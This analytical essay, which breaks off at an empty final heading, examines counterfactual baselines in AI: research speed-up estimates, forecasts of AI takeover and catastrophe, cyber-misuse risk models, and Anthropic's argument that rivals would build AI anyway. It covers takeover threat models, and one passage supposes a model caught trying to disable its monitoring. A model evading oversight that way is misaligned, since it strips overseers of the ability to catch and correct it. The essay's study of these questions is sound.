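Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. A strict reader could reply that if Anthropic would have expected a pace of 1.2 without AI, it has to reach twice that, or 2.4. METR's figures are too uncertain to establish whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic changed its position in the prospectus for its planned sale of shares. An earlier version said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, and an amendment on 10 November said that it had met it. Anthropic based this conclusion on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. On 9 November, its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that this model did not meet the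 threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

### Developers with and without AI

METR's 80% is a judgment about what Anthropic would have achieved without AI. A randomised trial could replace some of that judgment with measurement, and METR has run two with experienced open-source programmers. The biology trials assigned each person to one group. In METR's trials, developers described tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Each developer therefore worked both with and without AI, and the tasks without AI served as the baseline.

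The first trial used AI tools from early 2025 and, according to Dubach, covered 16 developers and 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers believed it had made them 20% faster. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the increase in time. The result is weak evidence about today's tools, but it is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed-up, including the roughly 12-fold gain that Cotra says Anthropic's staff informally report.

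The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by 18% among the returning developers (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% among the newcomers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

By then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which was a more serious problem for METR. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks unaided. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they were holding back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier, but it thinks the main reason was that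 they expected more from AI.

### What a vanishing control group does to the estimate

Developers hold back the tasks where AI would have helped most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which takes ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on six of them and eight hours on the other four, for a total of 38 hours out of 100, or 38%. If the developer holds back from the trial the four tasks where AI saves the most time, the researchers see only the other six, where AI saves 6 hours out of 60, or 10%.

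A year later, a better model saves eight hours on seven of the tasks and one hour on three. The developer now holds back seven tasks.

| | Time AI really saves | Time saved in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 38% | 10% |
| Second year | 59% | 10% |

AI has become much more useful, but the trial's result hasn't changed. If the next model saved eight hours on every task, the developer would submit no tasks and the trial would have no data. The trial can also miss AI's increased usefulness if the volunteers who gain most from AI are the first to drop out.

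Developers abandon some tasks after random assignment, which distorts the baseline. In METR's trial, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers mainly abandon long tasks, the control group is left with quick ones. This lowers the average time without AI, so AI seems to save less time than it does.

For these reasons METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound on AI's effect on these developers. But not every error makes the estimate too low. As in the biology trials, people used to AI may have become slower without it, which would exaggerate its benefit. Developers who run several AI agents at once also find it hard to say how long any one task took, because they work on something else while they wait. And some now choose different work because AI is good at it, so the hours saved overstate AI's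 value on tasks nobody would have attempted by hand.

METR has suggested several other designs, each with a drawback. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to take part. Researchers could set the tasks themselves, so that developers couldn't hold any back, but METR's trials were unusual because developers chose their own tasks. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would reduce selection bias in the tasks. But it would make recruitment harder, since half the volunteers would have to give up AI completely, and the trial would be worse at detecting an effect.

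A leading AI company would find such a trial even harder to run on its own staff. If AI makes researchers ten times as fast, a researcher who works without it for a week loses nine tenths of that week's output, and the loss grows with the speedup. Companies could still time people on a fixed set of research tasks now, while some can work comfortably without AI, and compare later models with those records. The records would go out of date as research changed, but they would still be measurements of people working without AI.

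## Forecasts of catastrophe and the response they assume

Anyone forecasting an AI catastrophe has to guess how fast AI will improve and how companies, governments and researchers will respond to the danger. Forecasters often don't say what response they assume. Two forecasters who agree about everything else can give very different probabilities because they assume different responses.

### How two forecasters can agree on everything

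Suppose Ana says that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 40%, and Ben says it is 15%. When they compare notes, they find that they hold the same beliefs. Both think the chance is 40% if nobody does more about the danger than people do today. Both also think that a serious response would cut the chance to 10%, and that there is a five in six chance of such a response. The overall chance is then

(1/6 × 40%) + (5/6 × 10%) = 15%

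Ana and Ben would accept all the same bets, but Ana gave the risk if nobody does more, while Ben gave the risk with the response he expects.

Neither figure measures how much good a particular effort would do. If a campaign for better regulation raised the chance of a serious response from five in six to nine in ten, the overall risk would fall to 13%.

| Quantity | In the example |
|---|---|
| Risk if nobody does more | 40% |
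| Risk given the expected response | 15% |
| Risk that the campaign would remove | 2 points |

Two forecasters can also give the same number but disagree about whether anyone can change the risk. Carla, like Ben, would answer 15% in a survey, but she thinks the risk will be 15% whatever anyone does, so she would think the campaign was a waste of money.

### What published estimates assume

The philosopher Toby Ord gave one of the best-known estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at one in six, including a one in ten chance from AI not aligned with human values. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or in some other way.

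Ord's one-in-six estimate already assumes that humanity will respond to the risks. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he put the risk at about one in three if people carry on mostly ignoring these dangers. He compared this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and thought humanity would probably remove one and could remove basically both if it made a full effort. On these figures, the response he expected would remove about 17 percentage points of risk, and a full effort about 33. Ord suggested that the 33 points should perhaps be the headline figure.

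He gave no such pair of figures for AI alone. His one in ten came from a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that they then lose control of the future.

Ord preferred to include the expected response because he found "business as usual" hard to define. It could mean that efforts stay at today's level or that they keep growing at today's rate. If the number of safety researchers had been doubling every three years, a forecaster who held that number constant and one who extended the trend would describe very different worlds, and both could call theirs business as usual. The drawback of Ord's choice is that anyone who issues a warning has to guess how many people will follow its advice.

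It is also unclear which catastrophes Ord's AI figure covers. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post by MichaelA, lists candidates including systems that seize power, well-meaning systems that make terrible mistakes, and systems that faithfully serve a malicious person. Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, so his one in ten could be anything from about 3% to 30%.

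Another widely quoted figure comes from AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), an interview with an AI safety researcher who was then a doctoral student. Shah guessed there was about a 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without additional intervention from "current longtermists". Longtermists give great weight to the far future and were prominent in early work on this risk.

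This forecast removes only one group's extra efforts. Shah still expected AI researchers to fix safety problems properly as they appeared. His example was fairness, where the discovery that AI systems were biased had led to a great deal of research. He also expected companies to be careful, because extinction would be as bad for them as for anyone else.

The condition attached to the forecast changed as people repeated the number. A comment on the LessWrong post *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* points out that the post gives 90% as the chance that AI systems will be safe "without additional intervention". A reader could easily take that phrase to mean without additional intervention by anyone, and "safe" covers much more than avoiding one route to extinction.

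Shah's 10% risk isn't comparable to Ord's one in ten. Shah's figure excludes the work he expected from longtermists, and when he included it, his estimate fell to about 5%. He guessed that a surprisingly large effort might bring it to 3% or 4%, and very successful work to one in 1,000. He later added four or five percentage points to his main figures after thinking more about sudden jumps in AI ability, and he stressed that all of these numbers were very rough.

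Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) multiplies six probabilities to reach about 5% by 2070:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The second 0.40 is the chance that failures, once serious, grow until AI has disempowered nearly all of humanity. It is well below 1 partly because people may notice the failures and correct them. If this growth were certain, the total would be about 13%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

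Ajeya Cotra states the condition for her forecast in the title of her 2022 essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She assumes that companies race to develop AI and make only basic safety efforts, and argues that those efforts would probably not prevent a takeover. A reader who expects much better efforts can accept this argument and still think a takeover unlikely.

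Surveys usually let respondents decide what response to AI risk their forecasts assume. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked researchers for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. Other respondents were asked a narrower question, about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording alone shifted the answers by more than the gap between many forecasters.

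In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave a much more urgent warning, telling an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. The quoted sentence includes neither a probability nor an assumption about the response. That assumption may matter less over three years than it did for Ord's century-long forecast, because governments have little time to do anything that would make the two kinds of forecast differ.

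| Forecast | Chance | Outcome and period | Response assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah, 2019 | About 10% | Extinction by AI working against people, no date | No extra work by longtermists |
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years | The response he expected |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | About 5%, later over 10% | AI disempowers humanity by 2070 | The response he expected |
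| Survey of researchers, 2023 | 5% (median) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | Left to each respondent |
| Christiano, 2026 | "High" | AI takeover within three years | Not stated |

The first three forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. They date from before ChatGPT came out, when most people had never used a language model and few governments had thought about regulating one.

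### Three default trajectories from 2025

Some forecasters describe a default trajectory in detail instead of giving a probability. Three works from 2025 start from the same technology but make very different assumptions about institutions.

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a scenario in which a leading American company automates its own research and soon has AI far more capable than people. The US government becomes closely involved but fears falling behind China. When evidence emerges that the newest system is misaligned, a small committee of officials and company leaders has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending they race on and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone, and in the other they slow down and researchers regain control. The authors first wrote the race ending, which they found most plausible. The scenario treats the rivalry with China and the small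 number of decision-makers as fixed, and leaves the committee's choice open.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations and laws adapt slowly. They assume that familiar institutions will keep working. They expect companies to hesitate to use unreliable systems where mistakes have serious consequences, regulators to write safety rules, and many people's jobs to consist of supervising AI. Their default trajectory therefore already includes much of what Ord would count as a response.

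Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whichever company or country built it. They hold fixed the methods and people's poor understanding of them. They think careful management can't make up for that ignorance, but governments can still prevent superintelligence from being built, and they want an international agreement to do so. Their forecast is conditional on superintelligence being built, so a reader who accepted the whole argument and thought governments had a 40% chance of preventing superintelligence would put the chance of extinction from it at about 60%.

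Stating their assumptions resolved Ana and Ben's disagreement, but it wouldn't resolve the one between *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can gain overwhelming power quickly, whatever governments do, while *AI 2027* describes it happening within months. METR's estimate that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before makes it harder to argue that development is slow. But Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about how fast people put AI to use, which METR's study didn't measure.

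### Warnings that prevent what they predict

If people take a warning seriously, they may prevent the disaster it describes. If the warning was about what would happen without a response, the absence of a disaster is then a poor reason for critics to call it wrong, because people did respond.

Suppose a pessimist puts the risk without further action at 40% and a sceptic puts it at 2%. They agree that a serious response would cut the risk by three quarters, to 10% and 0.5% respectively. An observer initially thinks each is equally likely to be right, and then no catastrophe occurs.

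| What people did | Chance of no catastrophe, if the pessimist is right | If the sceptic is right | Observer's new confidence in the sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60% | 98% | 62% |
| A serious response | 90% | 99.5% | 53% |

If no catastrophe occurs after a serious response, that is almost no evidence against the pessimist, who gave that outcome a 90% chance. It is only moderate evidence even if nobody responds.

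The absence of a catastrophe doesn't prove the pessimist right either, since the danger may have been overestimated. In a discussion of climate change, Ord distinguishes between reducing a risk and revising the estimate of it. People's efforts have lowered emissions compared with business as usual, and so have lowered the risk. Separately, evidence has emerged that the temperature is less sensitive to emissions than scientists had feared. That evidence lowered the estimate of the risk because the danger had been smaller all along, not because anyone had acted to reduce it.

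Telling these two explanations apart for AI requires looking at what happened between the forecast and the outcome. If testers catch a model trying to disable its monitoring, and retraining stops it, the pessimist gains some support even though no disaster followed. If companies drop their safeguards and capable models still cause no trouble, the sceptic gains some support. Forecasters could make this easier by publishing both the risk if nobody does more and the risk they expect. Publishing both would also help in arguments about delaying AI, where people on both sides use such forecasts.

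### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are a better subject for this kind of forecasting than human extinction, because they happen all the time and leave records. In December 2025 the organisation SaferAI published nine models of how AI changes the damage from different kinds of attack. They range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) calculate each type of attack's expected damage as

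yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Small increases in several factors can multiply into a large increase in total damage. In an invented example, 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $200,000 of damage, for a total of $20 million a year. If AI raised the number of groups by 20%, attempts per group by 25%, the chance of success by 40% and the damage per success by 10%, the total would be 2.31 times as high, or about $46 million.

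The researchers first estimated each factor for a baseline in which attackers have no AI or get negligible benefit from it. They used reports from security companies, police and government agencies, mostly covering the previous two or three years, and had an expert review each model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a companion paper, describes a test of this review. SaferAI secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one expert, and he objected to all three. That is reassuring, but the test involved only one expert, and he might miss smaller errors.

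The researchers next estimated uplift. They chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each of two hacking benchmarks. For each task, they asked what value a factor would take if attackers had an AI system that could do that task and all easier ones. For ransomware attacks on small companies, nine human experts gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to make about 50 estimates, each with a best guess and a range.

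This took too long to repeat for the other eight models, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security experts. On the ransomware model, where they could compare the two methods, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times Claude's.

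A computer then simulated the total yearly damage many times. Each time, it picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values. The results give a spread of possible totals.

With the best AI of October 2025, expected damage rose above the baseline in seven of the nine models. The increase was largest for phishing, although neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. Expected damage fell in the models of state espionage and of ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude attributed this to the AI tools of the time, which it said would get in skilled attackers' way and sometimes mislead them.

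Murray and colleagues also found a less interesting cause. The baseline ranges often included a small chance of enormous damage, which pulled up the average, and Claude tended to replace them with narrower ranges. For example, suppose an attack without AI has a nine in ten chance of costing $1 million and a one in ten chance of costing $31 million, for an average of $4 million. If an estimator decides that AI raises the typical cost to about $2 million but leaves out the rare disaster, AI seems to halve the average damage, even though the typical attack now costs twice as much.

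The models also leave out how defenders would respond, because the researchers think attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. The models assume, too, that attackers can get round any safeguards on the AI itself. Like Ana's, these forecasts assume that nobody does more. They are useful for deciding which defences to improve, but they aren't predictions of next year's losses, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

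This omission makes the models harder to check. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, if a model predicts ten times the baseline damage and real losses don't change, that is strong evidence against the model. That would be true if defenders had done nothing, but if companies had read the forecast and repaired their software, losses might stay flat even though the model had been right about the attackers. A fair test would have to measure defence too, for example by recording how often attackers tried each step as well as how often they succeeded.

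### When attackers already use AI

SaferAI could build a baseline for attacks made without AI because its data came mostly from before attackers widely used AI. In February 2025, a leading model still solved only 5% of the tasks on one of the two benchmarks. By the end of that year, some attackers were getting meaningful help from AI, so newer records increasingly describe attacks made with it.

Suppose there would be 1,000 successful attacks a year without AI, and AI doubled that to 2,000 last year. An analyst who mistakes the 2,000 for the baseline without AI and doubles it to account for AI will predict 4,000, counting AI's effect twice.

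Continuing to use the old records does not fully solve the problem, because crime also changes for reasons other than AI. Murray and colleagues note that ransom payments can vary wildly from year to year, and that one well-known gang, which used to encrypt data, now often steals it without doing so. If the police had broken up several gangs, there might have been only 700 attacks without AI. AI would then be responsible for 1,300 of the 2,000 attacks rather than 1,000, but nobody could work that out from the old records.

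Attackers who still avoid AI wouldn't make a good control group either. They may be the least skilled, or so skilled that they don't need it, and in both cases they would differ from attackers who use AI in more than their tools. METR had a similar problem when the developers who valued AI most dropped out of its trial.

Controlled trials could supply part of the missing baseline. Security professionals would attempt the same step of an attack with and without AI, and SaferAI hopes to register predictions beforehand and compare them with the results. But researchers can't recruit a foreign intelligence service for a trial, and trials don't measure how many people turn to crime because of AI. For those questions, SaferAI suggests looking for sudden changes in the data of security firms and large technology companies, and recording what the best open and closed models could do at the time.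 But attacks and AI are both changing so quickly that it is hard to attribute a change in attacks to a particular advance in AI.

Some decisions don't require a comparison with a world without AI. A hospital choosing how much to spend on security cares about the 2,000 attacks, whatever share of them AI caused. But a government deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know what difference the model makes, so it has to estimate what attackers would do with the other models they could still get.

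## The argument that someone else would build it anyway

Just as a government that restricts a model has to ask what people would use instead, AI developers ask what would happen if they stayed out of the field. They argue that if dangerous AI is coming whatever they do, staying out prevents nothing, and a careful company that joins may improve the odds of a good outcome. This is an argument from replaceability, the idea that an action makes little difference if somebody else would have done much the same. The baseline is a world in which the company doesn't exist and everybody else carries on.

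### The odds with a careful developer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He helped found Anthropic believing that a company that made these choices well could make the total risk lower than it would be without the company.

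Amodei expects part of this benefit to come through rivals, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they compete with it for staff. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

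A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggests some rough odds. Say that things have an 80% chance of going right if a careful company gets there first, and a 60% chance if anyone else in the race does. Suppose also that the careful company has a one in three chance of being first. The overall chance of things going right is then

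with the careful company: (1/3 × 80%) + (2/3 × 60%) ≈ 66.7%

without it: 60%

If rivals also copied enough of its methods to raise their own odds from 60% to 65%, the total would be 70%. If these figures are right, quitting the race would be a serious mistake.

The calculation leaves out any effect the company has on the speed of the race. If one more strong competitor makes everyone hurry, and this lowers every developer's odds by more than 6.7 percentage points, the world would be better off without the careful company, assuming that rivals don't copy its methods. Amodei acknowledges this tension, writing that a leading company can do more to improve other companies' practices, but that being ahead also accelerates the field.

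### An argument that anyone can use

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was "going to happen anyway", he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI that year. Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI and started Anthropic. Musk, who had also left, said in 2023 that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic. He launched his own company, xAI, which, like OpenAI and Anthropic before it, gave existing AI companies another competitor.

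Suppose the leaders of three AI companies each believe that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if their own company leads its development and a 60% chance if another company does. At most one of them can be correct, but all three will keep competing.

Dave Karpf, who has long analyzed the manifestos of technology executives, disputes the premise. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. He adds that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning the race. This gives Amodei a strong incentive to believe that the world needs Anthropic in front, though it doesn't make him wrong.

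### Pacing instead of pausing

Amodei wants the industry to slow down without stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he argues that a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are far more informative, so an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

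His plan separates steps worth taking alone from steps that are useful only if others take them too. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. He thinks limits on the speed of progress require agreement among companies in democratic countries, and eventually some coordination with authoritarian governments.

In the November essay he still calls stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But the company has already slowed down a little by itself, delaying pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026)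 reports that the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on more capable models.

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can also slow down alone without giving up its whole lead. If it were three months ahead, it could spend six weeks on safety and still be ahead.

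Even a delay has to be measured against a baseline. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Only someone who knew the original schedule could tell, though embedded evaluators might be able to check.

The stronger claim is that a full pause by one company would achieve nothing. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that such a pause would mostly hand leadership to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. But Lawfare quotes the company as expecting that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A LessWrong post, *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, notes that Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind,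 have said similar things. If all three mean it, each company is continuing only because it expects the others to continue. They could all stop, and none would then have a reason to restart. A company that assumes its rivals will continue whatever it does leaves that outcome out of its calculation.

The post proposes that Anthropic pause for three months, let outsiders verify the pause and ask other companies to join. It predicts that this would put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its main evidence is that after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, the head of Germany's information security agency called for a German AI safety institute. Several commenters are unconvinced. One thinks a company can make this gesture only once and would very probably fail, while another expects a better chance later, when more researchers at other companies are worried. The German example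 shows that governments respond to what a developer does, but it is weak evidence of how rivals would respond. Mythos Preview's hacking ability was also a more concrete danger than a future loss of control.

### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to hold back any dangerous model that lacked adequate safeguards, unless a rival went ahead without them. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for dropping the promise. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. American politics had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to provide the safeguards that much more capable models would need. The announcement cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

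GovAI's analysis describes the change in Anthropic's policy as a new starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. Under the new policy, it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place. If it knew exactly what its rivals were doing, the two policies might lead to much the same safeguards. The difference matters when it doesn't know, because it then stays at the starting point, which is now weaker.

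Anthropic's promises to delay a model under its new policy don't cover the situation that most people worry about, in which one careless rival is close behind. One promise applies when Anthropic is clearly ahead, but it lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor has and that costs about the same, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

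Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, has defended it. He thinks the old promise would have forced Anthropic either to pause, perhaps for years, or to prioritize security so heavily that the effect would have been similar. It also gave staff a motive to conclude that a model was still below the threshold. He expects that if Anthropic had stopped alone, it would have looked alarmist and its rivals would have recruited and raised money more easily. A company that is winning is better placed to propose a slowdown, just as a chess player with the stronger position can credibly offer a draw. Karnofsky can imagine circumstances in which a unilateral pause would be right, but he doubts that anyone can reliably specify them in advance.

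GovAI compares three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and invoke the exception, or drop it openly. It prefers the last, because a company relying on the exception would be tempted to argue that it added little risk even when it added a lot. GovAI also thinks that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic's own reasoning implies that the company should lobby more for strong regulation than it has.

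In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that it is better to withdraw a promise openly than to break it later. But he argues that people relied on this one, including some who decided to work for Anthropic or support it. He also notices a change in the baseline, since the old exception was only for responding to a less careful rival and Anthropic may now pass a threshold first. A company that goes first has to rely on a forecast instead of pointing to a rival's model, as does the argument for publishing weights because someone else soon will.

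Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made no sense to give up AI research when others were going ahead and "we're not actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem". Mowshowitz answers that "reality does not grade on a curve". He also expects Anthropic's decision to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the decision, which was based on the belief that rivals won't hold back, has made them somewhat less likely to hold back.

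### The world without Anthropic

Amodei's claim compares today's risk with the risk in a world where Anthropic never existed. A company that never existed would never have hired anyone, raised money or frightened a competitor, so imagining that world takes more than removing Anthropic from the present and leaving everything else alone. In the following invented example, the risk of catastrophe is 20% with the company.

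| What else would be different without the company | Risk without it | The company's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% | 4 points lower |
| Rivals lack the safety methods they copied from it | 27% | 7 points lower |
| Its researchers work for rivals and make them more careful | 21% | 1 point lower |
| Rivals have less money and more time to prepare | 16% | 4 points higher |

The changes in the last three rows could all be partly true at once. Working out the real figure would require answering at least the questions below.

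| Question | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Where would Anthropic's staff have worked? | Its founders came from OpenAI, and many recruits say that they chose it for its safety practices |
| Would investors have put the same money into rivals? | Anthropic says that its success attracts investment to the whole field |
| Would rivals be slower? | Leading US companies are close together, but some rivals train on Claude's answers |
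| Would rivals be less careful? | OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's |
| Would governments have done less? | Laws in California, New York and the EU drew on company policies like Anthropic's |

Amodei's best evidence is on safety policies. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since. But the British government was pressing AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit that November, so some would probably have written one without Anthropic's example. Anthropic may deserve more credit for the form of these policies than for their existence.

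The small gaps between leading companies are harder to interpret. They suggest that if one company disappeared today, another would reach the same point within months. But the companies may be close together because each is trying to keep up with the others. If so, a world that had always had one fewer competitor could be years behind ours, and we could not tell that from the present gaps.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Mowshowitz thinks the gain in safety doesn't justify the racing, because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. He adds that a company can raise others' standards from second place. Amodei says much the same in a footnote, though he thinks the effect is weaker. The argument for having a careful company in the race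 is therefore stronger than the argument for having it in the lead. A company close behind might keep most of its influence on safety and do less to speed up the field.

Nobody has published a serious estimate of these effects. Amodei's claim may be true, but there isn't yet enough evidence to tell whether the company has raised or lowered the total risk.

### Christiano's review of his own research

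Paul Christiano has tried to answer the same kind of question about a single technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which he helped develop. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Companies used it to turn language models into popular products. In his post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published in January 2023, two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Christiano considered whether this work had done more harm than good by bringing dangerous AI closer.

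Christiano argued that RLHF wasn't yet very important commercially, because developers could get nearly as far by training a model to imitate good answers. It would become more valuable with time, but the more valuable it became, the more certain it was that somebody else would have developed it. He also thought that a delay would have been worth less than it seemed, because people would have underestimated AI's abilities for longer, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they noticed. He saw a benefit in the work too, since he believed researchers needed a basic method like this before they could work on harder alignment problems.

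Much of his argument depends on how soon someone else would have developed RLHF. Suppose, with invented numbers, that RLHF made AI progress 10% faster. If others would have developed it six months later, the early work brought dangerous AI forward by less than three weeks; if five years later, by six months.

The choice of substitute matters just as much. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, found that people preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. This comparison makes RLHF look like a large advance, but the GPT-3 model had not been trained to follow instructions. The improvement was smaller over models trained to imitate good answers, which are the relevant comparison if developers would otherwise have used imitation.

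Critics pointed to the attention and money that ChatGPT had attracted. Christiano replied that a chatbot trained on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect. His claim can't be tested directly, and he was judging his own career. Still, his review is more useful than a general claim that someone else would have done it. He named the substitute and explained why he expected it to work, so others can dispute the details.

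### Worse off than one would have been

These disputes depend on what counts as harm. The counterfactual account compares how people fare with how they would otherwise have fared, and it works well unless someone else would have done the same thing.

Suppose an AI agent run by a company called Ash malfunctions and shuts down a city's hospitals, and 100 patients die. A rival, Birch, runs an agent with the same flaw. If Ash's agent had worked properly, Birch's would have shut down the hospitals an hour later, and the same patients would have died. On the counterfactual account, Ash harmed them only by shortening their lives by an hour. Birch did not harm them, because its agent never reached the hospitals. Philosophers call this preemption, in which one cause acts first and prevents another from producing the same effect.

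Now suppose that both agents act at the same moment and either alone would have killed the patients, which is a case of overdetermination. Neither company has left anyone worse off than they would have been without it, so on the counterfactual account neither has done any harm, although 100 people are dead. The temporal account avoids this result because the patients are worse off than before, but it also counts a patient as harmed by a drug that merely slows an illness.

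Derek Parfit discussed such cases in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. One of the five mistakes is to consider only the effects of each act by itself. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same time, and either shot would have killed him. Parfit accepts that neither shooter alone makes a difference, but he concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The people responsible are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the hospital example, that group is Ash and Birch together.

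Taken literally, the rule can pick out someone other than the companies. If a regulator could have stopped both agents with one order, the regulator alone is the smallest group, but few people would conclude that Ash and Birch had done nothing wrong.

Parfit also thought it a mistake to credit each person with an equal share of what a group achieves. He imagines 100 trapped miners whom four people can save by standing on a platform. You could be one of the four, or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If you leave, a fifth person will take your place. Your share of the rescue would be 25 lives, which is more than ten, but the miners will be saved either way, so if you stay, the ten die needlessly. Replaceability is the right consideration in this case, and a developer who says that a competent substitute is waiting is using the same reasoning.

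The other three mistakes are ignoring very small chances, ignoring very small effects on many people, and assuming that effects too small to notice can't matter. With eight billion people alive, a company that adds a thousandth of a percentage point to the risk of extinction causes an expected loss of 80,000 lives, even though the added risk may seem negligible.

### When courts set aside the but-for test

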